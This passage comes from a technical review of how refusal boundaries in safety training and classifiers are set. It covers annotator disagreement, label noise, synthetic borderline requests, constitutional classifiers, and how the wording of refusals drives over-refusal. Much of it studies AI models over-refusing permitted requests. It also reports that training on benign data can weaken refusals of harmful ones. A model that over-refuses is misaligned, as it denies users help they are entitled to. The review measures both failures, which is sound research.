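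Safety classifiers may pass the crossover early. Hacohen and colleagues mostly started with networks that had learned little about the classes, whereas a language model has already learned a lot about clickbait or poison before fine-tuning. Consistent with this, Google's larger model improved with a few hundred mostly confusable examples. The smaller model may not have learned enough beforehand to benefit, or it may have been too small for the task regardless of how Krause and Chang chose the data.

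### What a pool can't supply

All these methods choose from examples that already exist. In the sparse dataset described earlier, binary search would find the nearest example on each side of the threshold with about ten labels, but the boundary would still be off by 0.02 on average, just as it was with all 1,000 examples labelled. Active learning avoids labelling uninformative examples, but it doesn't add examples near the threshold to the pool.

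A larger pool helps, and unlabelled requests are often easy to collect. With 100,000 requests from the same source, the average error would fall to 0.0002, and the search would need only about seven more labels. Dasgupta describes a more extreme case, in which a small share τ of unusual examples makes an otherwise difficult boundary easy to find. The learner then needs very few labels, but the pool must contain at least about 1/τ examples. If one request in 10,000 is useful in this way, a pool of 1,000 will probably contain none.

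A new product has no traffic to draw examples from. Even a vast log may have none near the boundary, since users who expect a refusal may stop asking borderline questions. In either case, the learner could generate its own examples. Baum and Lang tried this with neural networks in the early 1990s. In their first experiments, another network supplied the labels and could classify any input they constructed.

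In a 1992 experiment, people labeled handwritten digits for a learning algorithm. To locate the boundary between a 5 and a 7, the algorithm constructed an image halfway between them for people to label. The halfway point between two digits in pixel space usually wasn't a digit, so the images often looked like random blurs that people couldn't label reliably. Language models can write borderline requests that people can read, but someone still has to decide which side of the boundary each one belongs on.

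## Labelling cases on which people disagree

Borderline examples carry the most information about where a boundary should go, but people label them least consistently. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement: raters misapply the rules, the rules are unclear, or the raters hold different values. They looked for all three in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted which conversations the person would call unsafe. They compared these rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels.

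### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

The DICES raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. This mistake can affect many labels, because a prompt and the response to it often get different labels. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) compared labels for prompts with labels for seven models' responses to them, and the two matched for only 50.46% of 41,944 pairs.

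Adding raters corrects mistakes only if raters make them independently. If each rater makes a mistake 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%. But if 60% of raters misread an instruction in the same way, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of 101 is wrong 98%. For mistakes like the one in DICES, Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control.

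Other raters disagreed because the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject was a safe response when a user said something objectionable. The experts called such responses safe, but some raters called them unsafe because the chatbot had neither refused nor corrected the user. The remedy is to add a sentence to the policy that settles the question, then relabel the affected examples. A larger panel would only give a better estimate of how raters split over the unclear rule.

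Differences in values are harder to resolve. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call the chatbot's reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Someone has to decide whose view the model should follow, or whether different users should get different boundaries.

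This example is also a case of deflection, so a clearer rule about deflection would favour one age group's view over the other's. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear rules and different values often overlap, and that their method shows what people disagree about but not why. A developer could learn more by clarifying the rule and asking the same raters again, because any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about values.

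Asking raters for their evidence also helps to rule out carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. When two raters disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, their highlights overlapped by more than half in 58.2% of cases. Many of them had evidently noticed the same words but disagreed about whether those words made the post hateful.

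The cause of disagreement also affects how a developer should combine labels. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) lists voting weighted by each rater's estimated reliability as a standard method. This method works better when raters disagree because some made mistakes than when they disagree because their values differ. If reliability is measured by agreement with other raters, the method will give less weight to a minority's view, however carefully its members label.

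### Who disagrees about what

Li and colleagues designed *PluriHarms* to study disputed requests. They assumed that people would disagree most about intermediate harm, and chose the 150 prompts on that basis rather than by measuring disagreement. They used a search algorithm to select a set that covered many kinds of harm and human values, with a target of 64% of prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels and 2% from the two extremes.

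The 100 raters, all based in the United States, supplied 15,000 ratings. They disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The assumption was therefore roughly right, although the disputed range extended further towards the harmful end.

A prompt's content predicted its ratings much better than the rater's background did. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People gave higher ratings to prompts involving immediate, tangible dangers, such as harm to children, than to prompts involving psychological or social harm. Raters who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, while male, liberal or more educated raters tended to give lower ones. Some traits mattered more for particular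 subjects, so a panel could agree about fraud but disagree about sexual content.

Personalisation made predictions more accurate. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 23% lower than the 0.254 it averaged when given the panel's average ratings instead. An error of about 0.2 is still large for a borderline request. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how each person uses the scale, since one person's 0.6 may mean the same as another's 0.4. The raters judged harm and didn't say when a chatbot should refuse, so their ratings don't directly show where each person would put the boundary.

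### How label noise moves the boundary

Suppose the policy's threshold is again 0.6, and the nearest training examples have severities of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75. With correct labels, the learner puts its boundary halfway between 0.55 and 0.65, at 0.6. If a rater wrongly marks the example at 0.55 as harmful, the boundary drops by the full gap between examples, to 0.5. The labels still fit a single threshold, so the training data contain no sign of the mistake. If the examples were 0.001 apart, the same mistake would move the boundary by only 0.001.

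With many examples, the effect depends on whether the disagreement is random or one-sided. Suppose labellers make random errors in judging each request's severity, and these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. Half the labels at 0.6 will be "harmful", so the midpoint stays in the right place. But the share of "harmful" labels rises gradually, from 10% at 0.536 to 90% at 0.664, so a model that fits these labels well will have a flatter slope than the policy requires. Doubling the standard deviation would double the width of this range without moving its centre.

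Now suppose that 30% of labellers put the threshold at 0.5 and the rest put it at 0.6, all with the same random error. The point at which half the labels are "harmful" moves down to about 0.576. The model becomes more cautious than the policy, and more labels from the same mix of people would make this bias more consistent.

Mishra and colleagues give a real example of one-sided disagreement. Two people labelled the same 1,050 prompt and response pairs, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. They agreed on 92.57% of the pairs, so the first must have marked 68 pairs that the second accepted, while the second marked only 10 that the first accepted. Random disagreement would have produced a much more even split.

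Labelling mistakes far from the boundary can do more damage than those near it if they cluster. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) showed that with two classes, uniformly random errors leave the best possible boundary in place until half the labels are wrong. But when errors depend on an example's features, even a small share of them can move the boundary. In experiments on artificial data, errors on examples far from the true boundary did the most harm because they created a new boundary there. A labelling team that treats every question about medication as harmful could have this effect, even if it makes few mistakes overall.

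### Relabelling difficult requests

In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues tested whether more careful labels help. They trained three classifiers on part of WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and kept prompts that the classifiers gave an average harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students wrote one sentence about what the user wanted from each prompt, then rated the prompt as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. For example, one prompt cast the assistant as a sharpshooter called Raven, but the user wanted help aiming in a video game, so the label was "completely safe".

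When raters disagreed on this scale, they usually chose neighbouring points. But even a one-point difference could cross the boundary, because "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbours. After Ferrao and colleagues reduced the scale to safe or harmful, the raters' kappa was only 0.55. If the two labels were about equally common, more than a fifth of paired judgements conflicted.

The new labels reversed the original ones for 27.5% of prompts, moving 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The original labels therefore contained a lot of noise but relatively little net bias.

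To test the effect on training, Ferrao and colleagues had a large model write an explanation for each label and trained a smaller model on the results. They kept the prompts and training procedure the same and measured F1 on held-out data. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Labels used for training | Held-out F1 |
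|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.800 |
| New human labels | 0.811 |
| New human labels and written intents | 0.822 |

Each step added only 0.011, and the paper reports no error range for the comparison. In another of its experiments, ten training runs on different sets of preference pairs had standard deviations of 0.010 to 0.013, so differences this small could be partly chance. The average may also understate the benefit near the boundary, because the tests weren't limited to borderline prompts.

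Written intents also help show why raters disagree. If two raters describe the same goal but choose different labels, they probably disagree about the policy or its values. If one describes a video game and the other a real shooting, at least one has misread the prompt.

### Majority votes, soft labels and dropped examples

A developer with several labels per request can train on the majority vote, train on the proportions of votes (called soft labels), or drop disputed requests. If three of five raters choose "harmful", the soft label is 0.6, while the majority vote gives a target of 1.

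These methods give different boundaries in the example where 30% of labellers are stricter. With large panels, a majority vote changes abruptly from "benign" to "harmful" at 0.576. Soft labels have the same midpoint but rise gradually, from 10% at about 0.48 to 90% at about 0.65. Majority voting therefore makes the boundary sharp again but doesn't correct its shifted position. If the developer drops every request on which fewer than 90% of raters agree, the training data has no examples in that range. A boundary halfway across the gap would be at about 0.565, and its slope would again depend on the training procedure.

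Soft labels usually make a model's uncertainty more realistic. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared them with majority votes on images, politeness ratings and pairs of sentences. On all three datasets, soft labels brought the model's predicted probabilities closer to the raters' actual split, reducing the measured gap by 13% to 32%. Soft labels also raised accuracy on the sentence pairs from 51.75% to 55.30%, but made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two datasets.

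When each example has only a few votes, training on the votes one at a time can work better than averaging them. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained an image classifier on one vote per image at a time, changing the vote as training went on. With five votes per image, this classifier predicted the full panel's votes somewhat better than one trained on soft labels, which average the votes. With all the votes, the two methods performed about equally, and both did much better than majority voting. Developers should therefore store every rater's label, since they can't recover individual votes from a majority verdict.

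None of this guarantees better decisions about disputed cases. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT on HateXplain in three ways:

| Training labels | Accuracy, raters agreed | Accuracy, raters disagreed | Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Each rater's labels learned separately | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

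Soft labels reduced overconfidence but left accuracy on disputed posts essentially unchanged. Accuracy is a questionable measure here because it treats one label as correct even when the raters split two to one. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found a larger benefit on one ambiguous dataset, where soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy beyond the gain from correcting the majority label. HateXplain's three votes per post may be too few to show how divided people are.

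Dropping the most disputed examples can help if their labels are mostly mistakes. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) compared offensive-language training sets with different levels of annotator agreement. Adding mildly disputed examples to those with high agreement raised F1 on the most disputed test items from 0.552 to 0.574, the best result of the combinations tested, so a model doesn't necessarily need the most disputed examples to handle disputed cases. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) similarly found that removing some ambiguous images improved a pedestrian detector, but warned that removing too many could make the data unrepresentative. Removing disputed examples would also leave fewer training examples near a safety boundary, so it makes sense to try clarifying the rule and relabelling them first.

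### When a gradual boundary is right

If the policy draws a definite line and raters disagree because they misapply it, the boundary should be sharp. Soft labels, which record how the raters split, would teach the model to be uncertain where raters made mistakes. If the disagreement reflects real doubt or different values, a gradual score can be useful, as long as someone decides how to act on it.

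Suppose answering a harmful request is four times as bad as refusing a benign one. A developer who wants to minimise expected loss should then refuse whenever the probability that a request is harmful exceeds 20%. In the earlier example with random error around 0.6, the probability reaches 20% at a severity of about 0.558. The developer can apply this rule to the score from a model trained on soft labels, and can change the cut-off later without retraining.

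The calculation works differently when people disagree over values. A score of 20% may then mean that a fifth of people object, and whether that justifies refusing is a policy choice. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that measuring how closely a model matches the raters' split tests its calibration, not the quality of its decisions.

A chatbot also shouldn't use a gradual score as its probability of refusing. If it refused a disputed request 40% of the time, and each attempt were independent, a user who asked three times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one answer. It would be better to send uncertain cases to a human reviewer, or to give less detail as the potential harm increases. To train a model to adjust the detail, a developer needs labels for how much is acceptable, and raters don't provide that when they only mark a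 request safe or harmful.

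## Adding borderline requests to refusal training

When a log contains too few borderline requests, a developer can have a language model write some, then train on them paired with refusals or helpful answers. López-Ávila and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They wanted it to refuse requests for political persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. Before training, the model refused 9.47% of 6,000 test requests that the policy forbids and 2% of XSTest's 250 safe questions.

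### Writing the requests

Because machine-written prompts tend to be repetitive, López-Ávila and colleagues split politics into subtopics, listed several things a user might want within each, and generated requests in the voices of 38 personas, from moderates to radicals. They discarded near-copies and set a target length for each request, because the generator otherwise produced mostly short ones. A model trained on these requests refused more of the forbidden test prompts than one trained on requests generated without length targets, with the widest gap on prompts of two to eight words.

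They also generated harmless requests that sound dangerous, covering the 18 types mentioned earlier, such as questions about morphine in academic chemistry or about liquidating assets in a venture-capital deal. Of the 12,175 prompts, 11,955 passed automatic checks. Coverage was uneven, with figures of speech and words with two meanings making up almost half of the set and 11 of the 18 types making up only 8% combined.

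Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, had models compete to produce harder prompts. One model wrote a request meant to look dangerous but be harmless, another judged whether it was unsafe, and the first used that feedback to revise it. Zhang and colleagues kept a request only if at least one model in a test pool refused it and a further model judged it harmless. This filter selects requests that models wrongly refuse, whether or not they are close to the threshold in severity. The final set has about 16,000 requests in 44 categories. A fixed set of models refused 40% of them on average, compared with 6% of the full OR-Bench set.

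### Selecting requests by hidden state

Running every candidate through several models takes a lot of compute. Pan and colleagues developed a method that takes less, Representation-Aware Safety Sampling (RASS), which uses the target model's hidden states. For each language, they collected 120 harmless prompts that several models refused, plus a set of harmful prompts. They reduced the prompts' hidden states to a few dimensions, subtracted the average position of the harmful prompts from that of the refused harmless ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction v.

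Each candidate τ is a harmless-seeming rewrite of a harmful seed prompt s. If g gives a prompt's position in the reduced space, the candidate's score is

score(τ) = [g(τ) − g(s)] · v / ‖g(τ) − g(s)‖

RASS is the cosine of the angle between v and the candidate's shift away from its seed. A score of 1 means the rewrite moved the prompt in exactly the direction that leads from harmful prompts to wrongly refused ones. But dividing by the length of the shift removes how far the prompt moved. If v is (1, 0), shifts of (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both score 0.6, although one is ten times as long. So RASS doesn't directly measure how close a prompt is to the boundary.

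It was still very good at finding prompts that some models refuse. Pan and colleagues used it to build MORBench, a test set of 8,400 prompts in seven languages. Llama 2 7B refused 61% of the English prompts in the test set but only 6% of those in the unselected pool. The difference was much smaller for some other models, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which refused 2.1% of the selected prompts and 1.6% of the pool.

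Training on the selected prompts had little effect. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned two models with DPO, using either RASS prompts or a random selection from the pool. Llama 2's refusal rate on MORBench fell from 32.6% to 31.8% with RASS prompts and to 32.3% with random ones. Qwen2.5's fell from 25.4% to 23.9% with RASS prompts and to 24.7% with random ones. Pan and colleagues give no error ranges for these differences. They also leave refusals of harmful prompts out of their main results, so the models may have become slightly more permissive overall.

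### Checking the responses

Each training request also needs a suitable response. López-Ávila and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write its own refusals by adding an instruction to refuse, then used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to check that each response was a refusal. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of 40,293 harmful prompts (the 19.88% mentioned earlier) had no usable refusal.

Dropping these prompts could make the trained model too permissive. If Qwen3-8B failed to refuse them because they seemed only mildly objectionable, dropping them would leave fewer harmful examples just above the threshold. By the earlier midpoint argument, the learned boundary would then move toward more harmful requests.

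López-Ávila and colleagues tried two repairs for prompts that the model had failed to refuse. "Graft" gives each of these prompts a general refusal that the model wrote for another prompt. "Escalate" tries the prompt again with progressively stronger instructions to refuse, and left only 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal. Neither repair was clearly better. After 12 passes through the training data, with the same general benign prompts included, Qwen3-8B refused 84.2% of forbidden political requests with Escalate and 79.5% with Graft, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 54.4% with Escalate and 79.2% with Graft.

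Replacing the benign responses also reduced over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues took about 5,000 general benign prompts from SafeChain, a public dataset, and replaced its responses with Qwen3-8B's own, which they checked with WildGuard. On XSTest, over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2% with single-shot refusals and from 25.2% to 4.4% with Graft, though harmful responses became slightly more common. Because they changed the source of the responses and the checking together, it is unclear which helped.

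### Pairing requests, and the risk of a giveaway

Training examples on either side of a boundary within a topic should differ only in intent. López-Ávila and colleagues had a model turn each harmful training prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a benign counterpart about the same event or institution. Their main boundary experiment added only the 4,986 benign counterparts, since the training set already contained the harmful originals. They produced the 1,539 held-out test pairs by running the same generator on an older set of prompts.

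Pairs can fail if something other than intent distinguishes the harmful half from the benign half. In both example pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues publish, the benign half is a question beginning with "What", while the harmful half is a command to advocate or write something. A model could get both pairs right by answering questions and refusing commands. Because the training and test pairs came from the same generator, a model using this shortcut could also score well on the test. A model could plausibly learn it, since Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful questions were worse at refusing harmful instructions.

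A developer can check whether wording gives away the label by training a very simple classifier on each request's first few words. If the classifier can tell harmless requests from harmful ones, the language model can use the same cues. The developer can also write test pairs with the forms swapped, such as the harmless command "Summarise how this region counts its postal votes" and the harmful question "What message would best frighten elderly voters into staying at home?" A model that has learned the intended distinction should do about as well on these as on the original pairs.

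### Choosing the proportion

The benign counterparts made up about 12% of the training mixture, which also contained 32,405 harmful requests with single-shot refusals and, it appears, 5,000 general benign prompts. Zhang and colleagues used a similar share, mixing 1,300 of their borderline requests with 12,000 general examples. Neither study varied the share to find the best one. Results with the small set of trigger-matched prompts in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* suggest that the relevance of the examples may matter more than their number.

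Meta varied the mix of harmful and borderline requests when it developed Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), supervised fine-tuning worked well when Meta carefully balanced the two, with a higher ratio of borderline examples in the more challenging risk areas. Meta didn't publish the ratios. It also included both kinds of request in preference training, and it found the quality of safety data more important than the quantity.

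The best mixture depended on model size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter version to reach comparable safety. The larger model was also better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones, so it could keep its violation rate low with less over-refusal.

Zhang and colleagues tested 29 released models on their benign requests and found no consistent effect of model size. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 78% of the requests and Llama 3.1 405B with 56%. This is compatible with Meta's result, because Meta compared many training mixtures at each size, whereas Zhang's team compared finished models that may have had different safety training. A small model can also do well on benign requests just by refusing few requests of any kind.

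There is no published formula for the share of borderline requests, so a developer could start with about 10% and adjust it separately for each subject. The over-refusal and violation rates for a subject show whether it needs more examples of requests to answer or requests to refuse.

### Training with two losses

López-Ávila and colleagues used different training objectives for the two sides of the boundary. For a harmful request x with a refusal y, they minimised the cross-entropy loss

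L_harmful = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to each word yₜ of the refusal, given the request and the words before it. Minimising this loss makes the refusal more probable.

For benign requests, they used a measure of how far the model had drifted from its original version, known as the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each position in the text, it is

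L_benign = Σᵥ π₀(v) · log[π₀(v) / π(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next word v, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave v. The loss is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

Suppose the original model would refuse a benign question 2% of the time, and training on harmful requests has raised this to 33%. If refusing and answering are treated as the only two options, the loss is

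0.02 · ln(0.02/0.33) + 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.67) ≈ 0.32

Minimising this loss pulls the trained model's probability of refusing a question towards the original model's, whether that was 2% or 50%. The loss can therefore prevent new over-refusal but can't correct over-refusal already present in the original model. This hardly mattered for Qwen3-8B, which initially refused very few safe questions. With an overcautious model, a developer would need to train directly on helpful answers, as Zhang and colleagues did.

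### Testing both sides

Training on harmful requests alone made Qwen3-8B very cautious. With the Escalate refusals and no benign data, its refusal rate on forbidden political requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three broader tests of harm fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though all the training requests were about politics. But it also refused 74% of the safe XSTest questions, up from 2%.

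López-Ávila and colleagues tested the benign counterparts in the mixture with single-shot refusals instead. They repeated the test on both models using Graft refusals and a new set of counterparts with checked answers. The table shows results on the held-out pairs, with d′ and c calculated from the published refusal rates.

| Model and training data | Harmful halves refused | Benign halves refused | d′ | c |
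|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, single-shot | 91.88% | 32.94% | 1.84 | −0.48 |
| With benign counterparts | 87.72% | 4.16% | 2.89 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, Graft | 90.6% | 53.0% | 1.24 | −0.70 |
| With benign counterparts | 87.8% | 4.6% | 2.85 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Graft | 85.3% | 82.0% | 0.13 | −0.98 |
| With benign counterparts | 81.0% | 28.7% | 1.44 | −0.16 |

Adding the counterparts made the models less cautious and much better at telling the two halves apart. In the first comparison, c rose from −0.48 to 0.29 and d′ from 1.84 to 2.89. If only the model's caution had changed, cutting refusals of benign halves to 4.16% would have cut refusals of harmful halves to about 54%, but they fell only to 87.72%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill could barely distinguish the halves before training on the counterparts, and its d′ rose by about 1.3.

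These gains are much too large to be due to chance. López-Ávila and colleagues repeated three of their training recipes with a second random seed, which changed refusal rates by at most 6.5 percentage points for benign halves and 3.1 points for harmful ones. In the first comparison, refusals of harmful halves fell by about 4 points, which is closer to the variation between seeds. But they fell in all three comparisons, so there is probably a small real decrease.

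It is less certain that the models learned to judge intent, because a difference in sentence form could account for some of the gain. The evidence also covers only political persuasion, and most experiments used one model and one seed. Some of the datasets López-Ávila and colleagues compared differed in more than one way, so smaller effects are hard to attribute to a single change.

The improvement also didn't extend to XSTest. In the two Graft comparisons, adding the benign counterparts left over-refusal there at 13.2% for Qwen3-8B and raised it slightly for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, from 18.0% to 19.2%. Learning which political requests to answer evidently didn't teach the models to ignore alarming words. Adding the surface-dangerous benign requests reduced over-refusal on XSTest, including when the mixture already contained the counterparts. A developer may therefore need both kinds of data,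 as the earlier comparison of missing examples and wrong features suggested.

### When benign data teach compliance

Benign data can weaken refusals of harmful requests. After 12 passes through a training set of only harmful political requests, Qwen3-8B responded unsafely about 0.2% of the time on the three broader tests. With mixtures that also contained general benign prompts, the rate was about 19%, compared with 26% before training. This may be because the KL loss pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, which included answering many harmful requests. Adding the benign counterparts made little further difference.

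*Discern Truth from Falsehood* found that training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse surface-dangerous ones. By the same logic, training it to answer surface-dangerous requests should make it more likely to answer harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning safety-trained models to answer benign requests they tend to refuse can increase their compliance with harmful requests. Developers should therefore keep refusals of harmful requests in the training mixture and retest the model on harmful requests whenever they add benign data.

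The content of the benign answers matters too. Zhang and colleagues argue that many borderline requests have both a safe and an unsafe reading. Their training answers point out both readings, respond to the safe one in detail, explain the concerns about the unsafe one and end with a caution. They added 1,300 of these examples to either Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset, or OpenThoughts, a set of worked reasoning examples. The table shows the share of responses they counted as successful after training Llama 3 8B.

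| Training data | Harmful requests (SorryBench) | Benign requests (hard OR-Bench) | Benign requests (FalseReject test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 94.7% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 95.6% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| OpenThoughts | 32.9% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

Adding FalseReject to the OpenThoughts training data raised the share of harmful requests the model handled safely from 32.9% to 97.8%, even though the added requests were meant to be benign. Examples of careful answers to borderline requests can therefore make a permissive model safer. Tulu 3 already produced a cautious model, and adding FalseReject to it mainly reduced over-refusal. General ability barely changed in either case.

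However, the scoring makes this approach look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues count a safe partial answer as a success for both harmful and benign requests, so a model that gave one every time would score 100% on both without distinguishing between them. Their training data encourage such answers. In the Tulu 3 results, much of the improvement was also specific to requests like those in FalseReject. Llama 3 8B's success rate reached 98.8% on FalseReject's human-checked test requests but only 64.7% on OR-Bench.

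### Other languages and topics

Borderline training examples in one language may do little to reduce over-refusal in another. On MORBench, Llama 2 7B refused 61% of the English prompts but 16% of the Japanese, 8% of the French, 6% of the Chinese and 1% of the Italian ones. Pan and colleagues selected different prompts for each language, so these rates aren't for the same requests. Still, a developer who measured over-refusal only in English would get a misleading picture of this model.

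Meta found that safety training in English did not transfer readily to other languages. Some languages benefited from data in other languages, while some needed more data of their own. Meta therefore collected safety data for each language and repeatedly added harmful and borderline examples while tracking both violations and false refusals.

More examples may not fix every failure to refuse harmful prompts in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* used a classifier to detect harmful prompts in these languages, then intervened in the model to make it refuse them. The classifier had missed most of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered, and adjusting its threshold would fix most of these misses. By contrast, the classifier had usually detected the harmful prompts that Qwen still answered.

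Transfer between topics is just as uncertain. López-Ávila and colleagues also built a dataset about religion but reported no results from training on it. Until someone tests this, developers should assume that each sensitive topic needs its own borderline examples and test pairs.

### Permitted and forbidden examples in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has used synthetic examples from both sides of a boundary to train classifiers that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Their chemical-weapons version permitted topics such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and restricted topics such as how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. A language model generated requests and responses for each category, and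 the researchers added translations and paraphrases to make the examples more varied.

The permitted examples also helped the classifiers catch harmful content. Sharma and colleagues trained one version on restricted examples and a fixed pool of ordinary benign text, and another on the same data plus the synthetic permitted examples. The addition improved robustness by more than 40%. This makes sense because they set the classifiers' thresholds to keep false alarms below a limit. If a classifier gives harmless chemistry lower scores, its threshold can be lower too, and it will catch more harmful content for the same number of false alarms.

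They then removed one group of non-restricted examples at a time: harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, or harmful requests unrelated to chemistry. Performance fell in each case, especially for the classifier that monitored outputs. In preliminary experiments, they reduced false alarms by finding subjects that an earlier classifier had wrongly blocked and adding them to the permitted list.

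But Sharma and colleagues left out one source of synthetic, supposedly benign examples because they resembled the restricted categories so closely that they made the training data noisier. One wrong label can move a boundary a long way, so adding a borderline request with an unreliable label can be worse than leaving it out.

On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They had a much larger effect on chemistry, blocking 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry-related user queries on top of the 3.6% that the chatbot itself refused. They also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. At the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes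 mainly to the classifiers' limited grasp of difficult chemistry, not to the training approach.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a successor on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but most of the difference can't be due to the new design, because a system of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic when they measured it themselves. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The systems also differed in architecture, underlying models and thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training examples contributed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as future work, generating synthetic data specifically to teach the intended boundary.

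## Moving the refusal boundary without more borderline requests

A developer can also reduce over-refusal by changing the responses to harmful requests already in the training set. A typical refusal combines a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a reason, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal. *Refuse without Refusal* tested the two parts separately.

The researchers took 256 harmful requests from the safety data of Bianchi and colleagues and had a language model rewrite the responses as statements only, reasons only, or a statement followed by a reason. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary Alpaca examples and used the mix to train base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They then repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples. The table shows the share of XSTest's safe prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

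| Safety examples | Statements only | Reasons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 70% | 35% |

With statements, the model refused more harmless requests at every step, much like the models in the earlier dose experiments. With reasons, eight times as many safety examples made almost no difference. Over-refusal in those earlier experiments may therefore have come from the wording of the refusals as well as their number.

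Training on reasons made the model only slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. With 256 examples, the model trained on reasons complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 6% of those in MaliciousInstruct, compared with 2% and 2% for the model trained on both parts. With 2,048 examples, its rates were 2% and 0%. d′, calculated from the AdvBench and XSTest rates, fell from about 1.8 to 1.3 as the number of statements grew, but stayed at about 2.6 with reasons. The extra statements made the model more cautious and also worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

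Other models showed the same pattern less clearly. As the number of reasons grew from 256 to 2,048, the share of safe prompts answered fell from 65% to 54% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 68% to 60% for Gemma 2 9B, though both still answered far more than when trained on statements. With 512 examples, Mistral 7B and Gemma trained on reasons complied with 12% and 11% of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, compared with 3% and 6% when trained on both reasons and statements. A developer who removes the statements should therefore retest the model on harmful requests.

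### Why stock phrases cause over-refusal

The extra length of reasons doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers kept only the first sentence of each reason, making it about as long as a statement, Llama still answered 74% of the safe prompts.

A fixed opening seems to be a large part of why models refuse safe prompts, even when its wording has nothing to do with refusing. Adding "Thank you for asking!" before every reason cut the share of safe prompts answered from 71% to 44%. Replacing the single stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones raised that share from 39% to 55%, and moving the refusal statement to the end of the response raised it to 60%.

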